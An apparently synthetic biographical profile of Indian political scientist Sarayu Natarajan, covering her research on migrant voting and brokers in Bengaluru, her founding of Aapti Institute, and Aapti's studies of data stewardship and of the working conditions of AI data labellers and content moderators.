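# Sarayu Natarajan: from research on urban politics to founding Aapti Institute

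## Education, early jobs and research on migrants' votes in Bengaluru

Sarayu Natarajan is an Indian political scientist and the founder of Aapti Institute, a research organisation in Bengaluru (formerly Bangalore) that studies technology and society. Her subject there is "equity and justice for individuals and communities", according to *Sarayu Natarajan*, a profile from the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. She spent years studying how poor migrants in Bengaluru depend on go-betweens before Aapti began to study the workers behind AI systems.

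Natarajan's doctorate centred on political brokers, local go-betweens who help residents reach officials and services and seek their votes for a party or candidate. Aapti's later research concerns data stewardship and data work. Data stewardship means managing data responsibly while the people it comes from keep a say over it. Data work is the human labour of collecting, labelling, checking and evaluating the data that AI systems need.

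### From law to political science

Natarajan took a joint degree in arts and law at the National Law School of India University in Bengaluru, then joined the consulting firm McKinsey. She next worked for Elevar Equity and Gray Matters Capital, which she has called social enterprise funds, meaning investors in businesses with a social purpose. Policy Forum's *Sarayu Natarajan*, a biography from her doctoral years, lists the funds' fields as microfinance (small loans to people banks do not serve) and education. The dates below come from *Sarayu Natarajan*, her entry in the online staff directory The Org.

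| Dates | Institution | Degree or post |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2006 | National Law School of India University | BA, LL.B. (Hons.) |
| June 2006 – April 2008 | McKinsey & Company | Business analyst |
| February 2008 – June 2010 | Unitus Equity Fund, now Elevar Equity Advisors | Analyst |
| August 2009 – July 2011 | Gray Matters Capital Foundation | Programme manager |
| 2011–2013 | School of International and Public Affairs, Columbia University | Master of Public Administration |
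| 2013–2018 | King's College London | PhD in political science and government |

The months given for these jobs may be inexact, because they make some jobs overlap by about two months in 2008 and by most of a year in 2009 and 2010. The order is more certain, since Natarajan gave the same one in 2015. INK Fellows' *Sarayu Natarajan*, a later biography, lists the same employers and degrees without dates. None of the jobs in these accounts was in government or public policy. Before her doctorate she worked in consulting and investment, apart from an elective seminar she taught to final-year students at her old law school in 2012, during her Columbia degree.

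She explained the change of direction to Aditya AK (2015) in *The Scholars*, an interview for the legal news site Bar & Bench. Contacts she made in the field while working for the funds first got her interested in political development. At Columbia she took some classes in the subject, became serious about it and decided to go further. She credited the university with opening her mind to an academic career, but she found some courses managerial, "about getting things done", and worried that many left her less room to think than she wanted. She also disagreed with the view of development and politics in others.

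She was more critical of legal education. She told Aditya AK that Indian law students are taught social science research methods very early and very quickly, and that nobody shows them how they might use those methods as lawyers. They also get no practice: "Nobody tells you to go out into the field and do interviews", and nobody gives them survey data to analyse. She thought that lawyers who look down on numbers "can be taken for a ride". Law school did teach her to stand back from a problem and argue both sides of it. She also got practice at researching context and wrote some 60 projects. She admitted that the school's name brings opportunities, and thought it unfortunate that a few such institutions get so much of the recognition.

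### The doctoral research

Natarajan did her doctorate at the King's India Institute, where scholars from several disciplines study India. She asked how poor people who move from the countryside to Bengaluru take part in its politics: who leads them, which brokers they deal with, and how they vote. She was far more interested in what lies behind a migrant's vote than in whether the migrant votes at all. By October 2015 she had "worked around two elections", the 2014 general election and the municipal elections that had just taken place, both during her doctorate. She mentioned them when Aditya AK asked whether she might go into politics herself, but did not describe what she had done during either.

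At that stage she offered two provisional observations. She said that whoever controls migrants' access to housing has a "pretty significant say" in how they vote, but added that this was a matter of degree and that she still hoped to establish it empirically. She also observed that migrants in the older colonies near the centre tend to live as individuals among other residents and vote with services such as a timely water supply in mind, while on the outskirts whole communities from other parts of the country have settled together. The two observations are consistent, since a person who arrives with a community and needs a place to live has more reason to listen to whoever can provide one.

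Her gender affected the evidence she could gather. Aditya AK asked about her "starfish" experiences, her term for the many ways a researcher's gender shapes the work. She said groups of women were much more comfortable with a female interviewer, but some older men in powerful political positions made interviews difficult with leering, propositions, invasive personal questions and put-downs. She had no solution to suggest. Beyond the personal hardship, this is a problem for a study of brokerage, because powerful men in party politics are among the people it most needs to question, and they may answer a researcher they are trying to belittle differently from how they would answer someone else.

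She took the argument further in an article for The Wire, an Indian news site, after the Karnataka state election of May 2018. The result was bad for the Congress party across the state, and Vaishnav (2018), in *Karnataka Election Results Confirm a Trend in Another Harsh Blow to Congress*, wrote that it left the party in a precarious position. In Bengaluru, however, Congress won 13 of the 26 seats with declared results, and its main rival, the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), won 11. Natarajan noticed that the two parties had won in different parts of the city. The BJP's seats were on average about 8.5 km from the General Post Office, which she took as the city centre, and the Congress seats were closer. The pattern had been much the same at the previous election.

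Her explanation centres on housing. Secure homes near the centre are scarce and expensive, so poor migrants settle mostly in the outer wards, often in unauthorised housing from which the authorities could evict them. Those wards have grown fast and have worse water, transport and sanitation. In a 2013 survey of ward quality by Janaagraha, a Bengaluru civic organisation, the bottom ten wards were all outer ones and the top ten all inner ones. Poor residents of the older districts, by contrast, often hold *hakkupatras*, documents that give them rights to their homes. Because their housing is secure, they can vote on other issues, and Natarajan's doctoral research found that local services stood out among their reasons. Congress had long-standing networks in these districts for supplying water, paving roads and putting up street lights. On the outskirts, a party could win votes by promising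 housing, and some BJP legislators had partly kept that promise by securing documents for people living on government land.

Natarajan writes that water and other utilities will matter to the BJP's continued success. If she is right about the inner districts, voters there should begin to judge the party by its services once it has delivered the secure housing they were waiting for, and a promise of housing would no longer sway them.

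Natarajan reports an R² of 0.35 between a constituency's distance from the centre and its share of unauthorised households, meaning that a straight-line relation with distance accounts for roughly a third of the variation in that share (a correlation of about 0.59). That supports the first half of the argument, that insecure housing is more common further out. She gives no figure for the second half, which links insecure housing to votes for the BJP. Constituency totals could not show whether that link exists because, as she points out, the outer constituencies also house many well-paid technology workers, and their votes may elect the BJP. Candidates matter too. The Janata Dal (Secular), a regional party, lost two seats near the centre after the men who had won them in 2013 moved to Congress a few weeks before the poll.

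Her interviews could help here, because they concern individual voters rather than constituencies. But in the article she does not say how many people she interviewed or how she chose the settlements, and her biographies name neither the thesis nor a supervisor. She was still a doctoral candidate when she wrote for The Wire in 2018, and The Org lists her degree as ending that year. In July 2019 she discussed the finished thesis on the podcast she co-hosted. According to the summary in IVM Podcasts' *Patronage networks in urban housing in Bengaluru* (2019), a "very specific type of service delivery" by politicians may decide urban votes more than ideology, caste or national concerns do, which is a stronger claim than she made in 2015.

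### Two experiments on related questions

While Natarajan was working in Bengaluru, two political scientists in the United States were studying brokers in the north Indian cities of Jaipur and Bhopal. *How Clients Select Brokers* (Auerbach and Thachil 2018) examines what poor residents look for in a slum leader. One such leader, whom they call Pavan, helps his neighbours get government identity papers and demand public services. The BJP, whose symbol is on his front door, expects him to turn his following into votes. Residents gave Auerbach and Thachil the names of nearly 1,000 leaders, about nine for each settlement, and Pavan could lose his following to any of his rivals. Theories of this kind of politics have often assumed instead that a poor voter has one broker and takes what he offers.

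They measured residents' preferences with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented candidates whose traits the researchers vary at random. Each of 2,199 residents in 110 slums compared two imaginary contenders for slum president. The profiles differed in ethnicity, party, ability to press claims on the state, and connections to local officials and to the party in power. Because the traits are randomised, researchers can treat the difference in win rates between candidates with and without a trait as the weight residents give to it. In a parallel experiment, people chose between possible neighbours, so that the researchers could separate preferences for leaders from preferences for neighbours.

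Residents preferred leaders from their own ethnic group, but they put more weight on signs of competence, above all education, and a candidate from another group could make up for that by being capable and well connected. Because hypothetical choices may not match real ones, Auerbach and Thachil also surveyed 629 actual slum leaders, and found that the traits residents preferred did distinguish the leaders from ordinary residents. Asked for the main reason they had obtained a party post, 56.8% of the leaders named their popularity in the slum, while 9.56% named existing ties to party leaders.

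Like Auerbach and Thachil, Natarajan found poor voters who care about what a politician can get done. The podcast's summary also gives caste little weight, much as Auerbach and Thachil give little weight to shared ethnicity. The two accounts differ on the power of brokers. Auerbach and Thachil describe residents who pick their leaders and can drop them, while the migrants in Natarajan's first observation listen to the person who controls their housing. Both may be true, and not only because the cities differ. A resident can fairly easily take a petition to another of nine leaders, but changing one's landlord, or whoever allots plots in a settlement, may mean losing one's home. Competition among brokers would therefore protect a tenant much less. The conjoint experiment could not have detected this because it did not vary whether a leader controlled the respondent's housing.

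The main advantage of open-ended interviews over an experiment is that they can turn up a source of influence nobody had thought to put on the questionnaire, as Natarajan's did with housing. Auerbach and Thachil knew this well, and designed the profiles in their experiment after a combined three years of fieldwork in slums. Natarajan's interviews cannot show how much housing matters compared with caste, party or water supply, or for what share of migrants it matters at all. The conjoint experiment does measure relative weights, for the traits it includes.

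The second study concerns political participation, which comes before the choice of a party. In *Overcoming the Political Exclusion of Migrants*, Gaikwad and Nellis (2021) asked why people who move to cities take less part in politics there than people born in them. They considered three explanations: migrants remain attached to politics at home, they can't get through the paperwork of registering, and city politicians shun them. With an Indian NGO, they recruited 2,306 migrants in Delhi and Lucknow who were not registered to vote locally. When they asked eligible migrants whether they would like to register in the city, 98% said yes, which is strong evidence against the first explanation.

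They then randomly chose half of those who were interested and gave them intensive help at home with applying for a voter identity card. This took place about six months before the 2019 national election, according to Gaikwad and Nellis in EGAP's *Priority Theme Spotlight*. Because the choice was random, the later difference between the two halves measures the effect of the help, which raised registration in the city by 24 percentage points and turnout by 20. If the help raised turnout only by getting people registered, about five in six of the extra registrants voted, so apathy was hardly the obstacle. In a random subset of neighbourhoods, the researchers also told politicians about the drive, and campaigning increased around the polling stations they had named.

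The experiment can show what would have happened to similar migrants without the help, which interviews cannot. It also bears on Natarajan's suggestion that the BJP kept its outer seats partly because other parties had not tried to win over the poor voters there. She urged parties to serve people in unauthorised housing. The campaigning in Delhi and Lucknow is evidence that politicians will pursue migrants once they know that the migrants can vote.

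But Gaikwad and Nellis measured whether migrants voted, which interested Natarajan least, and a rise in turnout does not show whose advice the new voters followed. According to her article, migrants on Bengaluru's outskirts obtained their voter cards over time or through local leaders, *thekedars* and *maistrys* (labour contractors and foremen). Gaikwad and Nellis note that people in informal settlements struggle to register because they lack title deeds and utility bills. Such men can then offer to help. An NGO provided the help in the experiment, but a migrant who registers through a contractor may be obliged to vote as the contractor wants. Heller et al. (2023), who worked with Janaagraha in Bengaluru, give some support to this worry. They found that a substantial part of citizens' participation went together with forms of brokerage "that compromise democratic citizenship".

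None of these studies measures how much the person who controls a migrant's housing influences the migrant's vote. A researcher could try to measure this by questioning residents of an outlying settlement before and after they receive *hakkupatras*, alongside residents of a similar settlement that is still waiting for them. If Natarajan is right, once residents have the documents, their votes should depend less on the landlord or leader and more on the water supply.

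## Founding Aapti Institute and her roles since 2018

Natarajan founded Aapti in October 2018, according to her entry in The Org. Her other biographies don't include a founding date. The year is plausible, since she was still a doctoral candidate in May 2018 and was introduced as Aapti's founder on a podcast she began in 2019. The month is less certain because The Org's dates for her earlier jobs overlap.

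In Datasphere Observatory's *Aapti Institute* (2025), a database entry, Aapti presents itself as a public body for research into how people experience technology in their daily lives. The entry also says it aims to produce research useful to both policymakers and people who build technology. Natarajan's title is founder, and Mozilla Foundation's *Astha Kapoor* lists Kapoor as co-founder and director. Unlike Natarajan, Kapoor had worked in government. Brookings' *Astha Kapoor* lists India's Planning Commission among her former employers, along with the consultancy Dalberg and the Self-Employed Women's Association. The titles don't show who runs what from day to day, and much of Aapti's public work carries the names of Kapoor or other colleagues.

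None of Natarajan's biographies gives a reason for her move from electoral politics to technology. The two subjects are similar in that political brokers and data stewards both act as intermediaries between ordinary people and a more powerful organisation, but it would be guesswork to treat this similarity as her motive.

After founding Aapti, she continued to engage with politics, hosting a podcast about how Indian politics works with Alok Prasanna Kumar, a lawyer at the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy in Bengaluru. IVM Podcasts' *Ganatantra* (2019) lists 59 episodes across 2019 and 2020. The hosts promised data and academic work in place of intrigue and personalities. In the first episode, IVM Podcasts' *Understanding Indian politics*, they set out to discuss what happens between elections and how policies that bring about change can themselves be political. The series includes the July 2019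 episode on her doctoral thesis. Kumar and Natarajan were explaining research to a general audience, so the podcast is good evidence that she kept up with political science, but not that she was still doing fieldwork.

### Two labs

Aapti divides its work between the Digital Public Lab and the Data Economy Lab. Vinay Narayan, a lawyer who was then a senior research associate at Aapti, explained the division to Maisie Kemp of the climate organisation Subak in an interview in *Tributaries*. He said the Digital Public Lab studies government technology and how technology affects human rights. For example, when the Indian government decided that most people would register online for a COVID vaccine, the lab analysed what this meant in a country where many people have poor digital access.

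The Data Economy Lab studies data stewardship. It began as a collaboration between Aapti and Omidyar Network India, a philanthropic investor, and the two held an event in New Delhi in January 2020. According to the Internet Democracy Project's announcement, *Data Economy Lab* (2020), the organisers hoped to influence the rules for non-personal data and policy on consent managers, the services through which people would grant or withdraw permission to share their data.

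Kapoor leads the Data Economy Lab. Narayan did not name a leader for the other lab, and Natarajan's biographies credit her only with founding the institute.

### Data stewardship among farmers and in schools

In *Data stewards in service of Artificial Intelligence*, Aapti researchers Sridharan and Girish argue that most data protection law depends on individual consent, which does little to protect people who face a stream of notices they cannot understand. They add that even informed consent gives people no say in what a company later builds with their data. They propose an intermediary, the data steward, as a remedy.

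Narayan gave Kemp a similar account with three aims. People should control who receives their data and for what purpose, they should get something of value in return, and the data should be available for the public good. These aims can conflict because some people will refuse to share their data if they can, and the remaining data may be less useful to the public. A steward therefore has to persuade people that sharing is worthwhile.

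Aapti ran into this difficulty with small farmers in India. It worked with the Open Data Institute in London, with funding from the Global Partnership for AI, to find out whether farmers could set up a data trust for climate action. In a data trust, people pool their data, or their rights over it, and trustees manage it on their behalf. This one was to be "bottom up", which for Narayan means that people come together without an outside organisation recruiting them. To take part, farmers would have had to record what they did and used on their land, then enter it on a digital platform.

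The researchers concluded that the trust was not feasible, mainly because farmers had too little reason to join. Farmers were not very concerned about climate change unless it affected their crop yields, they earned very little, and they had plenty of other work. One farmer predicted that anyone who asked for such records would be politely asked to leave. Poor rural internet connections make such schemes even harder. Narayan also described a related study of digital policy in agriculture, which found that the main documents were available only in English or, at best, Hindi, so many farmers in South India could not read the policies that affected them.

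This negative result is useful because the farmers objected to the work and the lack of any return, which better privacy rules or a more careful choice of trustees would not have addressed. A scheme that paid them, or told them something useful about their own crops, might have done better, but the study as Narayan described it does not show whether it would have.

The lab's work on schools was much larger. In 2023 Aapti and the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, invited proposals for improving how Indian schools govern data. Schools collect test scores and records of attendance and discipline. According to fundsforNGOs, which reposted the call, some schools store and manage this information themselves, while others use large technology companies as intermediaries. Government bodies and other organisations also ask schools for data, often separately and at different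 times.

The resulting study lasted nine months, covered ten states and drew on more than a dozen local experts. USAID, then the US government's aid agency, paid for it. Five working groups of academics, education advocates and data scientists each took on a project, and they met in New Delhi in November 2023 to compare what they had learned. India's education system has more than 265 million students in over 1.49 million institutions, according to the Mozilla Foundation (2024). So few experts could identify problems but could hardly measure how common they were, and the foundation's announcement includes no figures on this.

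It lists eight problems, several of which involve wasted effort. Teachers enter data by hand for no extra pay, officials ask schools for overlapping information, and schools struggle to use the results. The Ministry of Education and the NGO Pratham, which are responsible for the two largest education surveys, do not engage with each other. Rural schools often lack the equipment to report properly, which leaves gaps that can skew policy. Because many organisations handle the data, with different levels of access and skill, students' privacy is at risk.

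In the announcement, Kapoor said that students, parents and teachers "do not have the means to understand or challenge" how government and private providers use their data. She asked who collects this data, for what purpose, and what agency people have in the process.

The eight recommendations hardly address her point. Aapti and Mozilla proposed a central agency to collect education data once a year, payment for teachers who enter the data, and a data specialist in every administrative block, a subdivision of a district. They also wanted better training and internet connections, financial incentives for states that follow central standards, a change in how NGOs and private organisations fund this work, and leaderboards scoring schools on their use of data. A proposed "bottom-up feedback loop" comes closest to giving the people concerned a say, but it is meant to check whether the data is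 relevant and whether anyone uses it. None of the eight creates a data steward or gives parents a way to refuse a particular use of the data.

A central agency could reduce the privacy risk by cutting the number of organisations that handle the data, but it would also move decisions further from the school. Aapti and Mozilla also wanted the agency to promote open data. Narayan's interview suggests caution about this, because companies that already hold a lot of data are often best placed to exploit what becomes public.

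One working group produced a practical guide to education data, written by Subir Shukla, a former adviser to the Indian government on educational quality, and three colleagues with experience of large assessments and state data systems. *About This Website* is addressed to government officials, policymakers and researchers, and its advice is arranged under the headings that state governments use in their annual plans. An official could probably use it quickly, but it would be less helpful to a parent who wanted to challenge a school's records.

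The school study is therefore a better example of improving a data system than of data stewardship as Aapti defines it, which the farmers' trust tested more directly. Both projects belong to the line of work that Kapoor leads. Mozilla's announcement does not quote Natarajan, and she did not co-write Sridharan and Girish's paper or the 2020 taxonomy of data stewardship it cites, which is by Manohar, Ramesh and Kapoor.

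### Natarajan's publications and outside roles

Natarajan wrote a consultation paper, *The Governance of Digital Public Infrastructure*, with Avani Airan, Surabhi Hodigere and Soujanya Sridharan. Digital public infrastructure means shared systems, usually promoted by the state, on which other services run. Indian examples include the digital identity scheme Aadhaar and the payments system UPI. They argue that such systems already have a large effect on public services but that nobody has codified good practice for governing them. Drawing on examples from several countries, they propose a framework based on inclusion, privacy, collaboration and accountability. Natarajan is the last of the four named authors, and it is unclear how they divided the work.

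The paper matches the interests listed in her profile at OpenUK, an organisation that promotes open technology. Those interests are digital infrastructure, citizenship, and the inclusion and governance of technologies. Citizenship is the most clearly linked to her doctorate, but the profile gives no further detail.

Several organisations list her without explaining her connection to them. OpenUK gives her title at Aapti and a biography, while WSA, the World Summit Awards, gives only a biography. The Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras lists her in a section of its website called "Coin", but its profile of her does not explain the name. These listings might record an advisory post, a speaking invitation or a place on a jury, so they do not establish that she held an appointment. Her connection to INK Fellows is clearer because the website belongs to a fellowship programme, but her profile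 there gives no year. All of these profiles that state a current position describe her as the founder of Aapti.

In The Aapti Podcast's *Lasting Policy Implications of the Pandemic with Sarayu Natarajan*, Natarajan discussed what the pandemic would mean for Indian technology policy. She later talked to Shreya Thakur, a product manager at Wadhwani AI, about bias and women's influence on ethical frameworks for AI, in STEMPowered's *Navigating Gender in AI Ethics feat. Sarayu Natarajan*.

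Kapoor has the longer list of outside posts. According to Tech Policy Press' *Astha Kapoor*, it includes a visiting fellowship at Indiana University's Ostrom Workshop and positions on a World Economic Forum council on data equity, a task force on digital public infrastructure during the Indian and Brazilian G20 presidencies, and the board of the Global Partnership for Sustainable Data.

### The India AI Impact Summit

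In February 2026, Delhi hosted the India AI Impact Summit, the latest in a series of international meetings that began with a 2023 summit on AI safety in Britain. Aapti prepared for it with AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, and The Maybe, which describes itself in its *AI Impact Summit closed-door debrief* as "a media studio, consultancy, and collective". Together they published *Reframing Impact*, a series of twelve interviews with an opening and a closing essay.

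Each interview takes a popular term and presents a "frame" (the usual story and what is wrong with it) and a "reframe" (an alternative centred on people). *AI for Good* (Birhane, 2026) follows this format. AI Now Institute's *Introducing the Series* lists the other interviewees, including Timnit Gebru on "frugal AI", Meredith Whittaker on open source, Naomi Klein on climate and Joan Kinyua on "human capital". Natarajan is not an interviewee, her name is on neither essay, and any other part she may have had in the series is undocumented.

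Kapoor co-wrote the opening essay with Sumedha Deshmukh, Amba Kak and Mila Samdub. Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) thought the summits could create an illusion of progress by celebrating companies' voluntary promises. They also doubted the host's claim to offer a "third way" between the American and Chinese approaches to AI. In their view, many governments in the Global South advertise their populations to AI companies as customers and sources of data. More people then use AI, but the companies keep control of the models and computing power.

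Kapoor and her co-authors draw their best evidence from digital public infrastructure. In their essay on the AI Now Institute site, they point out that India's payments protocol is open and that its promoters presented it as a challenge to big technology companies, yet Google Pay and Walmart-owned PhonePe dominate it. They also say that algorithms deciding access to welfare have cut people off from benefits with little accountability. They are much harsher about this infrastructure, at least in tone, than the consultation paper Natarajan signed. The two positions are compatible, since a system can do harm because it lacks the governance that Natarajan and her co-authors propose. The audiences may also explain some of the difference. Narayan told Kemp that Aapti had learned not to be too critical when advising government and to bring solutions.

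In the closing essay, *Beyond Impact Lingo*, Deshmukh and Samdub (2026) judged that the summit had gone much as feared. Government and industry made vague commitments, mostly about adoption, while companies announced investments in data centres and India joined Pax Silica, a US-led grouping on technology supply chains. The investments and the agreement are matters of record, but their assessment of the commitments is less independent because they had also helped write the January essay that predicted the outcome.

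They advise critics to demand evidence for claims about AI, to track how words such as "sovereignty" have changed meaning, and to connect existing community projects. The last suggestion is the most hopeful and the hardest to carry out. Deshmukh and Samdub admit that such projects are often small and struggle to survive. Aapti's experience with farmers is more discouraging, because its researchers found no projects to connect and little wish to start one. Narayan had also noticed fewer bottom-up efforts in the Global South than in Europe and North America.

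Kapoor made a more specific proposal with Tim Davies of Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for communities to have a say over data. Writing in the Deccan Herald just before the summit, they objected to treating "democratisation" as wider access to AI, which they said makes people consumers when they should have the power to decide. They proposed holding AI systems to account through a process modelled on India's social audits, which states already use to let the public examine how officials have carried out a government scheme. An audit of a public works scheme can compare official records with what residents saw, but a welfare algorithm would be harder to check this way unless the government disclosed how the algorithm reached its decisions.

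Kapoor and Davies also organised the Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium, which ran alongside the summit. It was the second edition, after one at the Paris summit in February 2025 and an online meeting for Africa, according to the Social Science Research Council's *PAIRS*. CoRE Stack, an Indian project that took part, reported over 90 presentations. As an example of participation in practice, the project's app uses satellite-based AI to estimate changes in land cover, water and crops, and villagers can dispute the estimates before anyone uses them to plan. The team rarely mentions AI when explaining the app to villagers.

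Aapti was a partner in other events that week. Project Liberty's *Alignment for a Pro-Human AI Future* describes one of them, a roundtable on recommendations for the next summit, in Switzerland in 2027. Natarajan's name does not appear in these accounts either. Participants at the symposium also discussed companies that describe data labelling and content moderation as ways of including people in AI but exploit the workers who do them.

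## Studies of the people whose work trains AI systems

Data work starts before a company trains a model and continues after the model is in use. Workers first collect text, images, sound and video and discard what is unusable. Labellers then add the descriptions the model learns from. They might mark a comment as angry or friendly, transcribe a recording, or draw a box around every pedestrian in a street scene. After training, evaluators judge whether the model's outputs are accurate and safe. *Development of AI*, a brief by International Labour Organization (ILO) researchers Rani, Gobel and Dhir (2024), describes these phases as a loop because checking a model often shows that it needs more data. Content moderation is a separate job that overlaps with labelling, since a decision to remove a violent post can also help train an automatic filter.

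AI companies employ few of these workers directly. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), which Aapti wrote for the German development agency GIZ, describes six arrangements under which they work, drawing mainly on a typology by Muldoon and colleagues.

| Arrangement | How work reaches the worker | Usual terms |
|---|---|---|
| Open platform, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk | Clients post small tasks online | Independent contractor, pay per task |
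| Specialised platform | Workers complete training to get harder tasks | Somewhat better pay, no guaranteed income |
| General outsourcing firm | The firm assigns work to staff in its offices | Mostly short contracts, close supervision |
| Specialised AI data firm, such as Sama or CloudFactory | The firm trains staff for particular kinds of labelling | Contact with colleagues, several layers of monitoring |
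| A technology company's own system | Company staff post tasks for workers whom vendors recruit | Mostly independent contractors under confidentiality agreements |
| Hybrid, such as Uber's pilot in 12 Indian cities | Drivers take on labelling tasks | Extra income, unclear rules on hours and privacy |

A task may pass through several companies. In BehanBox's *Living In A Ghost World, These Data Workers Make the Internet Possible*, Aditi Surie of the Indian Institute for Human Settlements points out that labelling once done on Mechanical Turk now also happens at outsourcing companies such as Accenture, which could be working for Meta. The workers report to the contractor and may never learn who the client is. According to Priyam Vadaliya, a researcher at Aapti, some people apply for "customer service" jobs and discover only after signing a contract and finishing training that they will be moderating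 content, some of it violent. This arrangement also makes decisions hard to dispute. A client may refuse to pay for a 500-row spreadsheet because one entry is wrong, and the worker has nobody to appeal to.

Data work can go unnoticed even when it is not subcontracted. Chaudhuri and Chandhiramowuli (2024), in *Tracing the Displacement of Data Work in AI*, studied a data team inside an Indian AI startup and found that its relations with the startup's "core" technical team helped to hide its labour.

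### The first studies of Indian labelling firms

Aapti held a roundtable on data labelling on 16 June 2020 with Alex Taylor, who studies human-computer interaction at City, University of London. Three startups described their work. According to Aapti's *AI Data Labelling Roundtable Readback*, Playment used both freelancers and outsourcing firms, iMerit employed its labellers full time, and TaskMonk supplied software that clients could use themselves or with outside labelling companies.

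Playment's speaker said quality was the biggest problem for a labelling company. One way to check it is to slip in images whose correct labels the company already knows. Another is to give several people the same image and compare their answers, which costs more but tends to give better results. The readback calls the first method "consensus based" and the second "gold standard", the reverse of common usage. Playment preferred to rank its workers as makers, editors and checkers, with at least four to six people reviewing each task.

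Playment also assigned tasks based on workers' experience and performance ranking. TaskMonk often had an existing AI model label data first, then asked people to check the labels. The startups presented both practices as ways to get better data or work more efficiently. But a freelancer's income may depend on such a ranking. Aapti's later research is much more critical of algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor and rate work.

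The researchers at the roundtable asked more about the workers' lives. Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research wondered whether women who earn money from labelling decide how to spend it or hand it to the head of the family. Mary Gray, co-author of the book *Ghost Work*, argued that companies get good data by caring about the people who produce it. The organisers had invited startups, researchers and civil society leaders. The roundtable is good evidence of how firms organise and check labelling, but weaker evidence of pay and stress, since the firms had good reason to present themselves well.

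The larger study, *Just and Equitable Data Labelling*, also examined Indian startups. Aapti published it in February 2021, and Taylor chaired a launch webinar. The speakers came from the government think tank NITI Aayog, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), the labelling firm IndiVillage and Surie's institute. According to Taylor's university, now called City St George's, the speakers warned about weak labour rights and exposure to graphic material. They also weighed more skilled work, such as labelling X-rays, against the pressure to automate.

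The university's account does not mention Natarajan, but the reference list of the first GIZ report names her as the study's first author, followed by S. Mohamed and others. The report cites the study for the point that open platforms are the most informal arrangement and isolate workers the most.

### Natarajan at the Internet Governance Forum

Aapti's researchers next looked at how businesses' AI systems affect retail and gig workers, in UNDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Potential Impacts on Human Rights in India* (2022).

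Natarajan was listed as a speaker for a session proposed for the 2023 Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a United Nations meeting. The proposal, *Future & Sustainable Work in the World of Generative AI*, also lists Shakhlo Kakharova of GIZ as a speaker and Soujanya Sridharan of Aapti as facilitator. They planned to discuss workers on platforms where algorithms assign tasks, set pay and even dismiss people, as well as the workers who label the data from which AI systems learn. According to the proposal, neither group has a say or any way to hold companies to account. Possible remedies included independent audits and a duty to tell workers how an algorithm reaches its decisions. The forum's page for the session gives no time, room or report, so the session may never have taken place.

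Natarajan certainly spoke at the forum that October, in a session on AI governance. IGF's *Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) summarises her contribution with the help of an automated reporting tool, so the wording is not hers. She said that companies often outsource labelling to the Global South, where workers sort data into categories that Western companies have defined. In her view, this can introduce bias and reinforce imbalances of power. She welcomed smaller organisations' efforts to build language models for less widely used languages. She expected AI to create new kinds of jobs as well as destroy some, particularly in the Global North. She wanted its effects to be watched carefully so that working conditions are fair everywhere.

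An independent study supports part of her argument about categories. For *Whose AI Dream?*, Sambasivan and Prabhat (2022) interviewed 25 annotators, 10 industry experts and 12 AI practitioners in India. They found that the interests and values of people higher up dictated the annotators' work. This suggests that labellers have little say, but does not show how much bias results. Measuring that would require comparing their labels with those they would have chosen themselves. BehanBox describes a fictional example from the film *Humans in the Loop*, in which a labeller hesitates to mark a caterpillar as a pest because she has seen it protect the plant.

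### Online freelancers in India and Indonesia

*Lessons from Online Gig Work in India and Indonesia*, a chapter in a December 2025 UNDP report on AI and inequality between countries, examines whether generative AI replaces online freelancers or makes them more productive. Natarajan is the first of its five Aapti authors. Most of the work it discusses is programming, writing or design rather than labelling.

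They counted job postings before and after generative AI tools became public, both for tasks that AI already did well and for tasks at which it was still weak. If AI were replacing freelancers, demand should have fallen more for the tasks AI did well. They found only a weak effect, which was not statistically significant and could easily be due to chance. Later in the chapter they still treat it as a tentative sign of job losses, which gives it too much weight.

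They also interviewed three workers from each group and 12 experts, including researchers and clients. Freelancers used AI to brainstorm, draft, write proposals and do admin work, and some had noticed less demand for simple work. The team used these interviews to develop a framework with two factors: how well AI can do the task and how complex the work is. AI is most likely to replace people where it performs well and the work is simple, as in routine copywriting. It is more likely to help them where it performs well but the work depends on context and experience, as in product design. Where AI performs poorly, the team expects little effect on simple work and small productivity gains on complex work.

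The framework is a sensible way to sort jobs at a given moment, but jobs will move between its categories as models improve. There were also too few interviews to estimate how many freelancers are in each category. The chapter is meant to cover gender gaps, but the interviews did not capture them well, so the researchers relied on other studies.

The gap between what domestic and foreign clients pay may matter as much for inequality as AI does. An Indonesian freelancer said domestic clients might pay $200 to $300, while foreign clients might pay $600 to $900 for a similar task. If that gap is typical, finding clients abroad could change a freelancer's income more than a modest gain in productivity would.

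### The GIZ reports

Aapti returned to the subject of data work in a three-part series with GIZ. The first report covers working conditions and the third covers cross-border outsourcing. The second, GIZ's *Engineered precarities* (2026), covers algorithmic management. BMZ Digital's overview of the series, *Behind the Algorithms*, gives 2030 market projections of more than $57 billion for data labelling and $22 billion for content moderation.

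The researchers interviewed 38 experts for 45 to 60 minutes each and held three online consultations, on Africa, Southeast Asia and South Asia. They combined what they heard with academic studies, journalism and reports by campaigners. Sreya Nair researched and developed the first report. Natarajan is one of four colleagues thanked in the acknowledgements for contributions and guidance, so the findings should not be credited to her personally.

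The researchers found low pay and insecure contracts in all three regions. Some data workers earn $1.50 to $2 an hour. Contractors in the United States earned about $15 an hour for work on ChatGPT, while Kenyans doing similar work earned less than $2. Many contracts last under six months, and in Kenya some employers timed them to end before workers qualified for regular benefits. In South Asia, platforms often classify workers as independent contractors, which excludes them from minimum-wage laws and social security.

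Supervision can be severe. Employers use cameras and software that times each task and flags inactivity, and they often demand accuracy of 98% to 99%. Workers who miss their targets may lose bonuses that make up 50% to 70% of their pay. In the Philippines a whole team can lose days off because one member falls behind.

Content moderators also reported lasting psychological harm. The researchers cite studies and journalism linking the work to post-traumatic stress, depression and insomnia. Participants described counselling in Indonesia as generic, and workers there who take a wellness break may have to make up the time without pay. Non-disclosure agreements discourage moderators from talking about what they have seen, even to relatives or a therapist.

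Many of the most striking figures come from earlier investigations, and repeating them does not confirm them. The bonus figures and the Philippine team penalties are from a 2025 report by the labour rights group Equidem, and the pay figures for work on ChatGPT are from press reports. The consultations are more useful for explaining how a harm comes about. If a survey found that few moderators use the counselling their employer provides, someone who has done the job could explain that moderators are afraid of being fired, or that a break would count against their targets.

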